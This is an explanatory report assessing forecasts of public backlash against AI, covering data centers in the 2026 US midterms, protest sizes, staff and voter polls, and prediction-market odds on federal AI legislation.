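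*Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post apparently written in mid-2025, made a similar guess. It gave a "33%?" chance that within two years some flashpoint would make millions of people worldwide angry enough to support protests. It argued that the most likely cause was large-scale replacement of workers, or possibly a mismanaged government surveillance program.

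On February 28, 2026, more than 300 people marched through London to demand that AI companies support a pause. PauseAI (2026), one of the organizers, and Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* both called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. The Washington march in *AI 2027* would be about 33 times as large. But marches may be a poor measure of this backlash, because opponents of data centers could go to a council meeting or vote on a local ballot measure instead.

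Journalists came closer to the actual cause after the November 2025 elections, in which Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and two seats on the Georgia commission that sets utility rates. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) called data centers a possible "sleeper issue" for the midterms and noted that some observers expected a populist wedge issue. A month later, a Trump adviser told Niquette and Cook (2025), in *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried*, that Republican governors were the party leaders most worried about an AI backlash. The article reported more concern about electricity bills than about white-collar jobs.

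These writers correctly identified the cause a year early, though votes in three states had already strongly suggested it. The same article includes a less successful forecast by Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio, who didn't think local opposition would stunt the industry's growth in his state. The mayor of Lordstown, Ohio, though, said that data centers had just decided four council elections there. By one consulting firm's count, Ohio communities passed 21 of the 44 successful restrictions in November 2026.

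The companies with the most money at stake seem to have been slower to anticipate the backlash. In August 2026 Axios reported that it had caught the industry and the political establishment "flat-footed".

### What congressional staff expected

In Punchbowl News' April 2026 survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, senior congressional staff named the three issues they thought would matter most to Americans choosing candidates in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centers (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans), while 93% included inflation and the cost of living, and 74% included the economy.

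In the November exit poll, 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The gap between that figure and the staff survey's 6% doesn't measure the staff's error, because the two groups answered different questions. Staff were guessing about other people seven months ahead and could pick only three issues, while voters described their own vote and could call any number of issues major. The 6% is also a share of staffers, not their estimate of the share of voters. If every staffer had expected AI to be voters' fourth most important issue, the survey would have shown 0%.

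The staff who left AI out of their predicted top three issues were right. Hartig reports that in Pew's survey before the election, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which placed it 11th of 16 issues. But the staff weren't especially good judges overall. Only 5% expected voting rights or protecting democracy to make the top three, and 32% of voters in CNN's exit poll chose democracy as their top concern.

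The staff survey also couldn't measure how politically risky a position on data centers might be. When Pew asked voters about political leaders who support building data centers nearby, 61% said they dislike this and 8% said they like it. Among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked it and 14% liked it.

Other skeptics noted that many voters who fear AI don't treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from May 29 to June 3. The poll found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two. By subtraction, about 2% thought extinction was likely and also prioritized AI, so roughly two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI didn't think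 extinction was likely. Campaigners who want rules to prevent catastrophe therefore can't assume that the voters who care most about AI share their reasons.

### Whether a law would follow

Forecasters who predicted that Congress would not pass a binding AI law in 2025 were right. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* closed with a crowd forecast of 1% for such a law before 2026. Four forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* put the chance at 5%. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that the question on Polymarket, a betting market, also resolved as No. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025) shows the contract on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, trading at one cent on the dollar.

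One year without a law is weak evidence about which of these forecasts was best. The chance of seeing no law that year would be 99% if the true chance of one passing was 1%, and still 90% if it was 10%. It would take many such years to tell these two possibilities apart.

Forecasters gave higher odds for 2026, but the odds fell during the winter and spring:

- **Polymarket:** The price of a federal AI safety law by December 31 was about 28% in May, according to *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027*. On June 3 it was 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*.
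- **Kalshi:** The price of a law regulating AI by January 1, 2027, fell from 32% in the spring to 17% on June 3, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*.
- **A statute or an executive order:** Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which follows a Metaculus question, stood at 26% in May. In January it had been at 37%, but only three people had traded.
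- **Preemption:** Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* went from 38% in November 2025 to 24% in March 2026.

All these prices predate the summer's break-ins and the midterms, so they are not current odds. Some are also based on very little trading. The Kalshi contract, for example, had $31 in trading volume in the 24 hours before the June price.

Traders also thought some kinds of AI law were more likely than others. In October 2025, traders in Manifold's market *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave new limits on deepfakes a 43% chance of passing by January 3, 2027, and greater liability for harm caused by AI a 23% chance. Restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computing power, the option closest to frontier regulation, had the lowest odds of the six listed, at 13%.

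State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* describes the report's 2025 prediction of a constitutional conflict between Washington and the states over state AI laws. The Justice Department's task force and its suit over Colorado's AI law have since borne out that prediction.

### What would count as a law

Some of these questions could resolve Yes without Congress regulating frontier developers. According to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a law counts on Kalshi if it forbids products that use large language models, limits how companies train them, bars certain uses, or restricts trade in them with foreigners. A law that stopped Americans from using a Chinese chatbot would be enough. On Polymarket, a requirement for human oversight is one of the provisions that count, so a law on hiring software might qualify.

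The Metaculus question is closer to frontier regulation. It requires at least one new safety requirement on a private entity that develops or deploys AI models, such as a mandatory risk assessment or incident reporting. But an executive order would also count.

| If this became law | Yes on Kalshi? | Yes on the Metaculus question? | New duties on frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear, since audits and reports are not on the list | Yes | Yes |
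| Ban on AI companions for minors | Probably | Unclear | Only as sellers of chatbots |
| Ban on Americans using Chinese chatbots | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Limits on chip exports | Probably not | Probably not | No, except for those that rent out computing power |

These are readings of the published rules, and the people who settle each market could disagree. In 2025 they had to decide whether the Take It Down Act, which mentions AI, counted. Robinhood told traders that it didn't, because AI is only one way to make the intimate images the law covers.

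### Predictions and results

| Who | When | Prediction | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 10,000 people protest in Washington | Late 2026 | The largest AI march by February drew more than 300 people, in London |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 20% name AI as the top problem | October 2027 | Open; 1% named technology in December 2025 |
| Survey reviewed by Epoch AI | From December 2024 | 2% name technology as the top problem | End of 2025 | Too high; the figure was 0.625% |
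| Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence | Around the start of 2026 | 2% name technology as the top problem | December 31, 2026 | Open |
| Goldman | November 2025 | Data centers could be a sleeper issue in the midterms | November 2026 | Largely right; ads in more than 130 races attacked tech companies or data centers |
| Senior staff surveyed by Punchbowl News | April 2026 | 94% left AI out of voters' top three issues | November 2026 | Right about the ranking |
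| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 2025 | 1% chance of a binding federal AI law | End of 2025 | No law passed |
| Polymarket, on ClearMarket | June 2026 | 9% chance of an AI safety law | December 31, 2026 | No law so far |
| Kalshi, on ClearMarket | June 2026 | 17% chance of a law regulating AI | January 1, 2027 | No law so far |
| Manifold | May 2026 | 26% chance of a safety statute or order | December 31, 2026 | The June order was voluntary for developers, so it probably doesn't count |
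| Manifold | March 2026 | 24% chance of preemption | January 3, 2027 | No law so far |

### How vague wording and hindsight help a prediction

Gizmodo predicted that AI was "likely to be a major issue" in the midterms. The exit poll supports the prediction, but Cygnal's survey, in which AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, does not. A reader who liked the prediction could cite only the exit poll. Gizmodo added that AI would grow in importance if lawmakers and regulators continued to leave it unaddressed. This condition makes the prediction hard to refute, since almost any government action could explain a loss of interest.

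The phrase "wedge issue" causes a similar problem. Data centers became a wedge issue for Republicans if the term means an issue that divides a party's voters from its leaders, but they mostly didn't if it means one that divides the parties from each other. In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor, Tom Tiffany, ran ads against "data center David Crowley," a Democrat.

A backlash against AI could have many causes. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) attributes hostility toward AI to environmental damage, automation, warfare and psychological harm, including lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. A writer who predicts a backlash without naming a cause can claim to have been right if any of these provokes one.

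Friendly graders can also make a forecast look better. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years in AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of it, "He got it all right," followed by "Okay, not literally all." The forecast wrongly predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, one of its claims about public life, and put American chip restrictions on China in mid-2024, when they actually came in late 2022. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he had a reason to be generous.

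The scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, graded the 2025 predictions itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on the numerical measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Part of the difference may be that qualitative predictions are easier to satisfy. For example, the scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently", and the graders counted the faster pace of releases as a success. One reader took "frequently" to mean daily or weekly and gave the prediction only a B or B-minus, because the scenario never defined the word. The grading covered only 2025, so it didn't test the protest or the 20% figure.

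Luck can look like foresight when many people make predictions. If 100 commentators each picked one of ten possible causes of a backlash at random, about ten would name the right one, and readers would mostly hear from those ten afterward. To show skill, a forecaster has to be right repeatedly on questions whose measure, threshold and date were fixed in advance. Cotra's range of 1% to 7% is wide, but anyone can check it against Gallup's figures.

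### Forecasts still open

Most of the legislative questions close between December 31, 2026, and January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act on December 1, so a Yes resolution would probably require an unexpected step, such as a late clause in the defense bill. The chip limits that sponsors want in that bill probably wouldn't resolve the Kalshi or Metaculus questions as Yes.

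Several forecasts of public opinion will be resolved by the last polls of 2026. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* is about YouGov's final 2026 survey on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Traders put the chance of negative net sentiment at about 86%, but the chance that it falls below −30 points at only 11%.

The most dramatic forecasts run into 2027. The flashpoint in the Effective Altruism Forum post would have to come by about the middle of that year, and *AI 2027* puts its 20% figure in October. The October forecast may already be out of date. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, calculated that at the current pace the takeoff it had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for the slower growth it expects in computing power and research staff, it moved the takeoff to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.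 Fast progress in AI drives much of the public reaction in the scenario, so a later takeoff would presumably mean a later backlash.
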